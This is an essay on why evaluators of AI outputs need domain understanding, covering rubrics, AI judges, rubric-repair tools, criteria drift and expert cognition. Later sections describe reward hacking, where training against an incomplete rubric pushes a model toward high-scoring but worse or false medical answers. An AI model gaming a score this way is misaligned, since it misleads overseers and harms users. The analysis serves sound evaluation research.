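# Domain understanding as a prerequisite for good evaluations of AI behaviour

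## What an evaluation of AI behaviour consists of

An evaluation of AI behaviour is a procedure for judging what an AI system produces or does against a standard. The companies that build AI systems run evaluations throughout development, and academics, government institutes and business customers run their own. The evaluator is the person, group or AI system that judges, and the evaluatee is the AI system being judged. The standard usually consists of criteria, each stating one property that an output must have or must lack to count as good. Whoever writes the criteria can get them wrong or leave some out. Presumably, only an evaluator with domain understanding will notice. Domain understanding is a grasp of what the work is for and how its parts depend on each other, sufficient to judge the criteria as well as apply them. Whether evaluators need it matters more as AI systems take on work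 in medicine, software and science that many of the people judging it could not do themselves.

In an invented example of an evaluation, a man asks a chatbot what he can take for a knee that has ached for a week. His question is the task, and the chatbot's reply is the output. The evaluator has a checklist of five criteria: the reply names a non-prescription painkiller that works for joint pain, gives a dose within the limits on the packet, states how many days he may take it, lists the symptoms that call for a doctor, and uses plain words. The evaluator compares the reply with the checklist and reaches a verdict, such as five out of five. When the system being evaluated is an agent, which takes many steps on its own, the evaluator judges the whole series of actions. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of judging whether an agent harmed a human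 at some point in a long series of actions.

How much harm a mistake in the criteria does depends on how people use the verdict. If a company publishes the score, a bad criterion misleads readers, though they already have reason to be cautious about such scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, advises treating small gaps between companies' published scores as ties. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, found that scores on most of their tests had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when they kept the set-up the same.

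A company may also rely on verdicts to decide whether to release a system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. In the development programme they sketch, a high enough estimate leads to deployment, so an error could put a dangerous system into use.

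The verdict can also be used to train the chatbot. Training on a score creates optimisation pressure, which pushes the chatbot towards whatever outputs the evaluation scores highly, so a mistake in the checklist becomes part of the chatbot's habits.

### Ratings, rubrics and AI judges

Training from human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in Lambert's account it has three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Next, they show people two or more answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. The standard training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)),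 where *d* is the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The criteria lie partly in the written instructions to the raters and partly in the raters' own judgment, and nobody can recover them from the reward model's score. A preferred answer may also be incorrect because, as Lambert points out, raters choose the better of the answers they are shown, and sometimes all of those are wrong.

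A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to score an output. Lambert reproduces one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One item, tagged as a hard rule, requires exactly five artefacts; another, tagged as a principle, requires language that stimulates curiosity. Other rubrics use numerical weights. One scheme for science questions uses weights from 1 to 5, with −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. The grader marks each item separately as met or unmet and adds up the weights of those met, often dividing by the highest possible total. For example, an answer that meets items worth 5 and 3 but misses one worth 1 gets 8 out of 9.

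Adding up scores across criteria lets strengths offset weaknesses, which is inappropriate for some work. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of AI coding agents on 60 software tasks, has 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task, and sorts most of them by severity. The 374 most severe are gating criteria, which means that an attempt fails if it misses any that belong to its task. Deciding which criteria should gate requires a view of what the work is for. More than half of the gating criteria in *sudo L7* have no tag for functional correctness, meaning whether the software does what it should. Most of these concern matters such as whether the agent checked its work, communicated well and reported truthfully on what it had done.

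An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model, or its own. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the output and some instructions, and the model replies with a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It presents two answers to a user's question, lists factors to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail), and tells the judge not to let the order or length of the answers influence its decision. The judge writes a short explanation and then picks one answer or declares a tie. AI judges are attractive because they are much cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that one from a language model costs less than a cent.

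Judges can apply criteria with the same name very differently. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares three open-source tools that each had a built-in criterion called faithfulness, meaning how closely an output keeps to the source text supplied with the question. MLflow scored it from 1 to 5, Ragas gave 0 or 1, and LlamaIndex gave yes or no. The tools also gave their judges different instructions. If a team switched tools, its faithfulness score could change even if its product didn't.

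### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The wording of criteria matters more for some tasks than for others. In November 2024, Leike published a post on "crisp and fuzzy tasks" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on its correct answers. One of Huyen's examples is writing a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A computer can run the code and check that it returns 5 for 15 and 20. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

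Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could say what makes their answer right. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned only with fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, by which they mean that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Crisp tasks still require some thought about criteria. For example, a function that always returns 5 would pass a test whose only inputs are 15 and 20, if 5 is the right answer for those inputs.

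Crisp tasks are easy to grade, so they make up a large share of published tests. The forum post *benchmarking real work* argues that these tests tend to overstate what models can do, because many of the tasks let a model improve step by step against a score, and models are unusually good at such tasks. The post also discusses ways to grade fuzzier work, such as asking the maintainers of a software project, who are responsible for what goes into it, whether they would accept a change that an AI system wrote. The maintainers judge the change without written criteria, so the quality of their verdict depends entirely on what they understand about the project.

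The arrangement also assumes that the maintainer can follow the change. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. Huyen compares the supervisor to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution. One approach is to split a judgement that people make badly into smaller ones that they can make well. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this as a way to give better training signals on fuzzy tasks.

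### Facts, and effects on people

Verdicts also differ in what makes them valid. Some are valid because they match a fact outside the evaluation. For example, the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20 is 5 regardless of what anyone thinks, and a drug dose is either within the safe range for a given patient or outside it. Others are valid because they report how a reply affected a person, who is the authority on whether it offended her, whether she could follow it, and whether she felt it exposed something private.

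Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*. They compared users' own perceptions of privacy and helpfulness, in scenarios involving sensitive information, with the ratings of AI judges standing in for users. They see a need for more studies with actual users and for judges that better estimate users' perceptions. If an evaluation is meant to measure perceived privacy, an AI judge that disagrees with the users is wrong about it, however well it reasons about data protection.

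The two kinds of criteria therefore require different knowledge. To judge criteria about an outside fact, the evaluator has to know the subject and what would count as evidence in it. To judge criteria about effects on people, the evaluator has to know who the people are, what they were doing when they met the output, and whether the question they were asked captured what they felt. Many rating scales mix the two kinds. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale that reserves the top mark for an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". The man with the sore knee can best judge whether the reply was clear to him, but his satisfaction is poor evidence of whether the drug is safe for him, which is a fact about his body.

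### Applying criteria and judging criteria

Evaluators do two jobs that people often treat as one. They apply criteria, which means taking a checklist as given and deciding whether the output meets each item. They also judge the criteria, which means deciding whether the checklist has the right items. The case for domain understanding mainly concerns the second job.

Suppose the chatbot recommended ibuprofen for the knee. It gave the dose on the packet, set a limit of a few days, listed the warning signs and kept to short sentences. An evaluator correctly ticks all five items on the checklist, and another evaluator or a competent AI judge would do the same. But the man already takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. The chatbot never asked what else he was taking. No item on the checklist covers that question, so applying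 the checklist more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

An evaluator judging the criteria starts with the purpose of the advice, which is to relieve the man's pain without harming him. Whether it does so depends on the drug and the dose, but also on his other medicines, his kidneys and any history of stomach ulcers. The checklist covers only the drug and the wording, so it leaves out the patient. The evaluator adds a criterion that the reply asks about other medicines before it recommends a drug, and probably makes it gating, because clear wording cannot make up for advice that causes a bleed.

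The evaluator only needed to know that common painkillers can interact with other drugs, not that this particular man takes warfarin. A pharmacist would notice the gap at once, but a careful lay person who had read the leaflet might notice it too, so the example doesn't show how much understanding an evaluator needs.

The harm of leaving the checklist uncorrected is clearest in training, where it would teach the chatbot not to wait for the man's answer. A reply that asks about other medicines and then gives the same advice gets no extra marks for asking. A reply that asks and waits, as a good pharmacist might, loses three of the five marks because it doesn't name a drug, a dose or a number of days.

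Rubrics often deliberately separate writing the criteria from applying them. For science questions, Lambert reproduces a prompt that asks a language model to write a rubric and requires every item to be self-contained, so that non-expert readers need no outside information. This is sensible because it lets cheap graders, human or AI, apply the criteria consistently. But it also means that the rubric's author, rather than the grader, must understand the domain. If the author overlooks something, a grader who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice.

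Some projects have experts review the evaluation criteria as a separate task from judging an AI's answers. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method) for AI agents doing professional work, had 71 experts from eight professional domains review its draft tasks and rubrics. The experts could keep a criterion, recommend a change to it, set its importance or point out a missing requirement. They often disagreed with the drafts. Across 32,274 criteria, they made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split, or roughly one for every eight criteria. That count does not include defects the experts missed.

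Evaluators can also keep judging their criteria after grading begins. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from domain experts, lay users and language models before and after the evaluators saw outputs. The criteria changed between the two stages. An evaluator who has read the reply about the knee, and pictures the man going to the chemist with it, may well think of his other medicines, which had not occurred to them when the checklist was blank.

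## Faulty and missing criteria

The checklist for the sore knee had one missing criterion and three faulty ones. No item covered the man's other medicines, and three items took marks from a chatbot that asked about them and waited for the answer. A missing criterion is a property that matters to the purpose of the task but that nothing on the list covers. A criterion is faulty if it rewards bad work or penalises good work, or if nobody can decide from the evidence whether an output meets it.

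*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) sorts such mistakes into four defects. The paper's system of AI agents, also called RubricCraft, is designed to find and repair defects in rubrics. An unfair criterion fails attempts that do what the task intended. An incomplete rubric has no criterion for some important difference between attempts. A non-discriminating criterion gets the same verdict on every attempt. A non-checkable criterion cannot be settled from the evidence, so the same judge may reach a different verdict on a second look.

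### Reading a rubric against differing attempts

In one example, a user asks for a Total column on the third-quarter sheet of a small sales workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric has three criteria: the sheet gains a column labelled Total, each total equals the sum of that row's monthly figures, and the other sheets stay unmodified. One attempt has a formula in every row. Another has the same totals pasted in as plain numbers. A third has formulas but also a restyled header on a different sheet.

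The live formulas and the pasted totals get the same score, because both put the right numbers under the right label. But if the user later corrects an August figure, the formula updates the total, while the pasted number stays wrong without any warning on the sheet. The rubric is incomplete because it misses this difference. The criterion about other sheets is non-checkable, since it is unclear whether restyling a header counts as a modification. All three attempts pass the criteria for the label and the sums, so those criteria are non-discriminating here, but they should be kept because a fourth attempt might get the sums wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat a constant verdict only as a reason to look at a criterion again, because every attempt may in fact meet a safety requirement.

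That rubric is fair, but a real task in their study was graded unfairly. The task was to fix the errors in a financial model of a leveraged buyout, including typed-in values that should be formulas. One AI system replaced a typed-in rate of 0.053 with a link to a cell where the workbook already calculated the same rate. The benchmark's checker compares an output with a reference workbook cell by cell. It found all 21 target cells correct but failed the output because 46 of the 4,436 cells that should have stayed the same did not match the reference. The first mismatch it reported was the new link, which was the kind of change the task required.

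Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a rubric just by inspecting it, because a criterion's fairness depends on what competent solvers produce and a rubric's completeness depends on how solutions differ. This seems slightly too strong. Someone who has maintained spreadsheets for years would probably know to require live formulas before seeing any attempts, because they have often dealt with totals pasted in as fixed numbers. An evaluator without that experience can partly make up for it by reading attempts.

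They are only partial because attempts differ in many ways that don't matter. The three workbooks might also have different column widths or fonts, and comparing them reveals those differences along with the pasted totals. To see that the pasted totals matter, someone still has to know that people edit sales figures after the totals are in place.

### How RubricCraft repairs a rubric

RubricCraft divides the work among four AI roles. A solver produces several attempts at the task, using different models, reasoning budgets and set-ups so that the attempts vary. If they were all excellent or all hopeless, nearly all the verdicts would agree and there would be little to compare. A grader then marks each attempt against each criterion and cites the evidence for its verdict. This evidence is needed to tell whether a criterion with a high failure rate is unfair or simply hard to meet.

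An analyser reviews the resulting grid of criteria and attempts. It re-examines the evidence behind failures to see whether the attempt or the criterion was at fault, looks for differences between attempts that no criterion covers, and estimates how much each defect would change the score. A fixer then edits the rubric. In the sales example, it would add a criterion for live formulas and specify whether formatting counts as a modification. The grader regrades the attempts with the revised rubric, and the cycle repeats until the rubric passes validation or the permitted rounds run out. An accepted rubric is then frozen, so the process, which averages about 14 model requests per task, runs only once.

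To test the rubrics, the researchers had three AI models each attempt 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheet work. They compared RubricCraft's rubrics with prompt-only rubrics, which the same model wrote from just the request and the original workbook. The same AI judge applied both. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the reference workbook. With RubricCraft's rubrics, the judge passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% with the prompt-only rubrics. It failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepted, compared with 2.6% with the prompt-only rubrics.

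Most of that improvement came from a better-designed rubric generator that had seen the right answer, not from comparing attempts. In the main run, RubricCraft worked from a single model's attempt at each task. Its generator could also see how the reference workbook differed from the original, which the prompt-only generator could not. When the researchers graded one model's outputs three times, the prompt-only rubrics passed 47.3% of the wrong ones, while RubricCraft's first drafts passed 32.7%. Its repaired rubrics passed 32.1%, so repair added almost nothing.

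A second run gives better evidence for comparing attempts. In it, RubricCraft repaired the same first drafts using the attempts of all three models, and it changed 29 rubrics. Across 27 tasks with repaired rubrics, the rubrics' coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Twenty of the 29 changed rubrics were for tasks where the single attempt had produced no objection. AI agents audited 19 of these 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

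The faulty references make the results hard to interpret, because "wrong" in this study means that an output disagrees with the reference. On the audited tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of one model's supposedly wrong outputs, up from 11%, though there were only 19 such outputs. Some of the rise came from rubrics correctly overruling bad references, but some came from faulty repairs, such as one that accepted a mistake all three solvers had made. When three solvers agree with each other and disagree with the reference, either the solvers or the reference could be wrong, so someone has to work out the right answer instead of relying on the majority. The auditors here were AI agents, which may be prone to the same mistakes as the solvers, and the researchers validated the repairs on the same outputs they later graded.

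RubricCraft was also built and tested only on spreadsheets. Wrong outputs could be counted because a program can compare a spreadsheet's cells with a reference, which it can't do for a care plan or a legal brief.

Some non-checkable criteria need better evidence rather than rewriting. The AI systems had saved their workbooks without computed values, so the judge sometimes evaluated the formulas and sometimes read out-of-date numbers. With these files, RubricCraft's verdicts changed between gradings on 16.5% of outputs. After the researchers recalculated the workbooks in Excel, the rate fell to 9.1% with the same rubrics.

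### Finding defects without any attempts

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tried to identify flaws in rubrics from their content alone. They took 60 rubrics written by people and damaged copies of them, for example by deleting criteria, merging them or rewriting them so that an empty answer could satisfy them. A statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified which of eight kinds of damage it had 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

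The classifier compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, so this result isn't the counterexample to Hasanbeig and colleagues that it appears to be. The clearest sign of a missing criterion was that the rubric had become shorter, but a rubric that was incomplete from the start has no complete original to compare it with. A language model that was given only the task and the rubric, as a real reviewer would be, named the right defect 56.7% of the time. It recognised undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time, so it isn't much help as a reviewer.

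Aich and colleagues also looked at wrongly weighted criteria, a defect that RubricCraft's list doesn't include. Of the 48 expert-written rubrics they could score, 10 tended to put more weight on criteria that a panel considered less essential. The panel was five expert characters played by a language model, so the human author may have been right in some of these cases.

### Two terms from the theory of testing

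People who design examinations have dealt with these problems for much longer. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick names two major threats to the meaning of a test score. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct, the quality it is supposed to measure, such as knowledge of history. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant difficulty makes some scores too low, as when weak readers fail a history paper because its language is too hard. Irrelevant easiness makes others too high, as when some pupils already know a passage in a reading test well.

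An incomplete rubric, such as the knee checklist, is a case of construct underrepresentation. An unfair criterion adds irrelevant difficulty. A criterion that a chatbot can satisfy with a stock phrase, such as advice to see a doctor, adds irrelevant easiness.

The other two defects, vague and non-discriminating criteria, fit Messick's terms less neatly. Messick's construct-irrelevant variance is reliable, meaning that it would recur if the same people retook the test. If a judge's verdict on a vague criterion is close to a coin toss, it adds noise and makes the score less reliable. But if the judge always misreads the criterion in the same way, the error is systematic and Messick's term applies. A non-discriminating criterion adds no variance on the attempts being scored.

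Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment, and attempts to reduce one can make the other worse. The prompt-only rubrics in the spreadsheet study were almost five times as long as RubricCraft's, which gave them wider coverage but also more chances to be wrong. They covered 57% of the required fixes, compared with 46% for RubricCraft's, but contradicted 14% of the benchmark's requirements, compared with 2.6%.

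Deciding what is irrelevant also requires a view of what the test is for. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This might be called irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, the knee checklist's item about plain words would be irrelevant in a test of whether the chatbot knows pharmacology, but it matters a great deal if a worried man has to follow the advice.

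*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) extends Messick's idea, arguing that any rubric with finitely many dimensions must underrepresent creative work, because a good piece can succeed in a way nobody anticipated. That may well be true, and it probably applies to much professional work too. But the argument doesn't show how much a given rubric misses, and a gap that exists only in principle may do little harm.

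### Criteria drift

Evaluators often find missing criteria while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading.

The researchers built EvalGen, which suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks, and watched nine practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a language model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. One noticed that some outputs contained hashtags such as #Nike while others had the plain name, and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's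 hard to know until you see it," the same participant said.

When graders' criteria drift, their earlier grades become unreliable. Several participants went back to change theirs. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, just to stay consistent with previous grades. Another, who had chosen criteria before looking at outputs, thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

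Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare the participants to teachers, who often revise a marking scheme after seeing their pupils' errors. Their study was too small and too short to show whether criteria settle after a few hundred outputs. The participants were experienced at building AI products, but nothing suggests that they specialised in picking names out of text. Some of the apparent drift may have come from learning an unfamiliar task, in which case specialists' criteria would drift less.

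### When outputs bias the criteria

Seeing outputs can distort an evaluator's criteria as well as reveal gaps in them. Two of the nine practitioners first required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most names. An observer can't tell from the change alone whether they had realised the rule was too strict for the purpose or had got used to the model's mistakes and lowered their standard.

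Szymanski and colleagues found some support for the objection. Their study compared the criteria of ten experts in nutrition or mathematics teaching, ten lay users and five language models. After all three groups had received the same outputs, their criteria converged on features of those outputs. The researchers warn that relying on language models alone at this stage could fit the criteria to flawed responses. The experts drew most on professional knowledge before they saw any output. One dietitian, given only a request for breakfast advice, required cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre.

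An omission is even harder to catch when all the outputs share it. If every chatbot recommended a painkiller without asking about other medicines, comparing their replies would not reveal the missing question. RubricCraft has this weakness because it looks for missing criteria in the differences between attempts.

One response is to take criteria from the work of human professionals. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that rubrics built from prompts or model outputs miss standards that practitioners follow without stating them. For instance, securities firms' reports on companies always have a section on risks, even when nobody asks for one. The researchers collected at least 20 real documents for each of 57 financial occupations and had a language model extract the standards that appeared in at least 60% of them. They then compared their rubrics with ones written from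 the prompt alone, measuring the share of standards from a separate set of documents that each covered. In 27 specialised occupations, their rubrics covered 99.1% and the prompt-only rubrics covered 78.0%. Coverage was nearly equal, at 90.7% and 89.2%, in the 30 occupations whose documents are common on the internet.

The pattern makes sense, since a language model can reproduce conventions it has read many times. But the test favours the method, because the rubrics and the standards used to judge them came from the same type of document. No practitioners checked the results. The comparison was with prompt-only rubrics, so it doesn't show that rubrics built from model outputs do worse. A practice found in most professional documents may also be just a habit rather than a sign of good work. If those documents routinely left out something they should include, the rubric would leave it out too.

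Another approach is to separate the criteria an evaluator sets before seeing outputs from those added afterwards. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write rubrics this way. The person who wrote each question first wrote a model answer and used it to set the positive criteria, which list what a correct response must contain. These stayed the same for every AI system. After reading each response, the grader added negative criteria for its errors, such as an invented proverb, and gave each a penalty.

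This keeps the models' habits out of the definition of a good answer while still letting the grader penalise errors that nobody foresaw. It also makes scores harder to compare, because two responses to the same question face different lists of penalties, and a grader who misses an error imposes no penalty for it. In this study a single expert graded each response, so the scores don't show how many errors went unnoticed. The positive criteria also depend on the model answer, and will lack anything its author forgot.

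### Optimising against an incomplete rubric

A missing criterion does the most damage when developers train a system on the score. Suppose a chatbot has 10 units of effort for each reply. It spends *x* on information that the rubric rewards, such as doses and warning signs, and the remaining *y* on making sure the advice suits the patient, which the rubric doesn't measure. Let the value of the reply be *x* times *y*, because information that doesn't suit the patient is worthless, however much of it there is, and so are careful questions that lead to no advice.

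| Effort on what the rubric measures (*x*) | Effort on what it omits (*y*) | Score | Value (*x* × *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

As training pushes the score from 5 to 10, the value falls from 25 to 0, and it falls faster as the score rises. It drops by 2 per point between 5 and 7, by 6 per point between 7 and 9, and by 9 over the last point.

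Below a score of 5, however, a reply's value rises with its score, from 9 at a score of 1 to 21 at a score of 3. A company that checked its rubric early in training would therefore find that it worked well. Further optimisation then pushes the chatbot into a range where the same rubric rewards worse replies.

The harm depends on two assumptions. The first is that *x* and *y* compete for the same effort. If *y* stayed at 5 whatever the chatbot did, the value would be 5 times *x* and would keep rising with the score. The second is that neither part can replace the other. If the value were *x* plus *y*, it would stay at 10, and training on the score would neither help nor harm. An evaluator therefore has to know how the parts of the work depend on each other to judge whether leaving out a criterion is dangerous.

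Adding the missing criterion isn't always enough. If the evaluator adds *y* to the rubric at half the weight of *x*, the score becomes *x* + *y*/2, which equals 5 + *x*/2, and the chatbot still scores highest by putting everything into *x*. With equal weights, every reply scores 10, so the score gives training no guidance. If *y* has the larger weight, the chatbot scores highest by putting everything into *y*, and the value is again zero. No choice of weights leads training to the best reply, because a sum lets more of one part make up for a lack of the other. A gating criterion works better. If a reply fails unless *y* is at least 5, the highest passing score is at *x* = 5, where the value is 25. Setting the gate well takes knowledge of the domain, since with a gate of 2 the highest passing score would be at *x* = 8, where the value is only 16.

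*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the rubrics that developers use for training. Aich and colleagues examined 60 human-written rubrics and found that a response that failed one criterion the simulated panel considered essential could still keep, on average, as much as 95% of the score if it met all the others.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed something like the worked example in practice. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions, using a fairly accurate AI judge to apply a rubric to each answer. Three stronger models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On seven-point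 scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics' criteria probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead.

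The paper describes this evidence as correlational, since the model was not retrained with a better-balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. The verdicts on overall quality also came from AI judges, which might undervalue a long answer that a patient would find useful. But the same three judges reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, so the result is hard to attribute to judges misapplying the criteria. Overall quality fell about twice as far in a separate run with a less accurate judge, which suggests that applying the criteria more accurately limited the damage but did not make up for the missing criteria.

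Developers can address defects in a rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This should make it harder for the model to exploit the wording of any one criterion, but it can't make up for missing criteria.

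## What it means to understand a domain well enough

An evaluator who adds other medicines to the knee checklist has noticed that what else the man takes affects whether ibuprofen is safe for him. Someone could miss this despite knowing a lot of facts about ibuprofen, knowing the word "anticoagulant", or having sold painkillers for years. Facts, vocabulary and practice all help, but an organisation that selects evaluators by testing for any one of them may not get people who understand the domain.

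### Understanding as a grasp of dependencies

A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this example to distinguish knowledge, which can consist of isolated facts, from understanding, which includes a grasp of how things connect. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig also treats grasping the relations between pieces of information as central to understanding. Catherine Elgin argues that people who grasp these connections can do things others can't, such as drawing new inferences and applying what they understand to new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one they have never seen before.

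Grimm (2014) argues in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* that the objects of understanding are primarily causal relationships in the world, rather than a set of propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm later argued that understanding a structure means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will affect, or fail to affect, the others.

The advice about the knee has such a structure. An evaluator who understands it can change one thing and work out what follows. If the man takes warfarin, the risk of bleeding rises even though the dose is the same. If the wording is less clear, the drug is no more dangerous at the stated dose, but he may take too much. An evaluator who knows the checklist only as five separate rules can't work out these effects.

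Being told the reason for a rule isn't always enough. Alison Hills points out that someone can accept an explanation on another person's word with only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. An evaluator might learn that the checklist should cover other medicines because drugs interact, and repeat this correctly without knowing whether the same item belongs on a checklist for a skin cream. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding one person can pass to another by telling them things. One view is that this works when the listener already has the right concepts. If so, a rubric that gives reasons for its criteria will help a nurse more than a grader with no medical background.

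Some philosophers doubt that understanding involves any special mental ability, but an evaluator needs the abilities whether or not they are special. It is harder to say which dependencies a person has to grasp, since any piece of work has far more than anyone could learn. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that one leading account of scientific understanding does not ensure that a person grasps the appropriate ones. In evaluation, the purpose of the work largely determines which ones matter. The colour of a tablet, for example, depends on its coating, but that has no bearing on whether the advice relieves the man's pain safely.

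### What experts see in a problem

*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) showed how understanding a subject differs from familiarity with its terms. Eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics were given 24 textbook mechanics problems. Each student sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers. The undergraduates and doctoral students made almost the same number of piles, averaging 8.6 and 8.4 respectively.

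The two groups' piles were very different. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked nothing alike but that a physicist would solve using conservation of energy for both.

In a second study, the researchers wrote new problems in which appearance and underlying law varied separately. Two of the problems were worded in terms of energy but required conservation of momentum. A novice filed both under "Conservation of Energy", so the novice knew the name of a law of physics but applied it to the wrong problems.

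In a third study, people had three minutes to say everything they could about problems of a given type. On inclined planes, one novice talked at length about angles, friction, masses and heights, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with the laws that might apply and gave the conditions for using each one. The novice's account contained much of the same material but lacked those conditions.

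A novice's rubric for physics answers would probably reward mentioning friction or naming the conservation of energy. A language model could satisfy those items with an answer that uses the wrong law. An expert could write an item that checks whether the conditions for the chosen law hold.

Reading more carefully would not have closed the gap between novices and experts. In a separate exercise, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words in each problem that helped them judge its difficulty, and the graduate students almost always circled a subset of the words the novices circled. When Chi and colleagues asked two physicists what had led them to their approach, the physicists often cited features that the text did not state, such as the absence of external forces. They had inferred these features from words that the novices had also read.

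These studies were small and covered one subject, and nobody in them judged criteria. Mason and Singh later gave a similar task to three classes of more than a hundred students each. Their paper, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, treats sorting by principle as only one of several proxies for expertise. The experts in the earlier studies also made mistakes. In the second of those studies, one graduate student disagreed with the researchers' classification on four of the 20 problems, and a professor who had thought about the solutions for longer disagreed on one.

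The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, both of which require more than knowing a field's vocabulary. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work fluently with its practitioners, which outsiders can acquire by spending a long time among them. A journalist who has covered surgery for twenty years may be able to follow surgeons' disagreements and ask questions they find useful, without being able to operate. These abilities may not be enough to judge surgery.

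### When experience leads to sound judgement

Experts can also be skilled without being able to explain what they are doing. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers who questioned them about specific incidents identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

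Other experienced professionals have confident intuitions that are worth very little. In a long study of political forecasting, highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement and Klein the successes of experts, but they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

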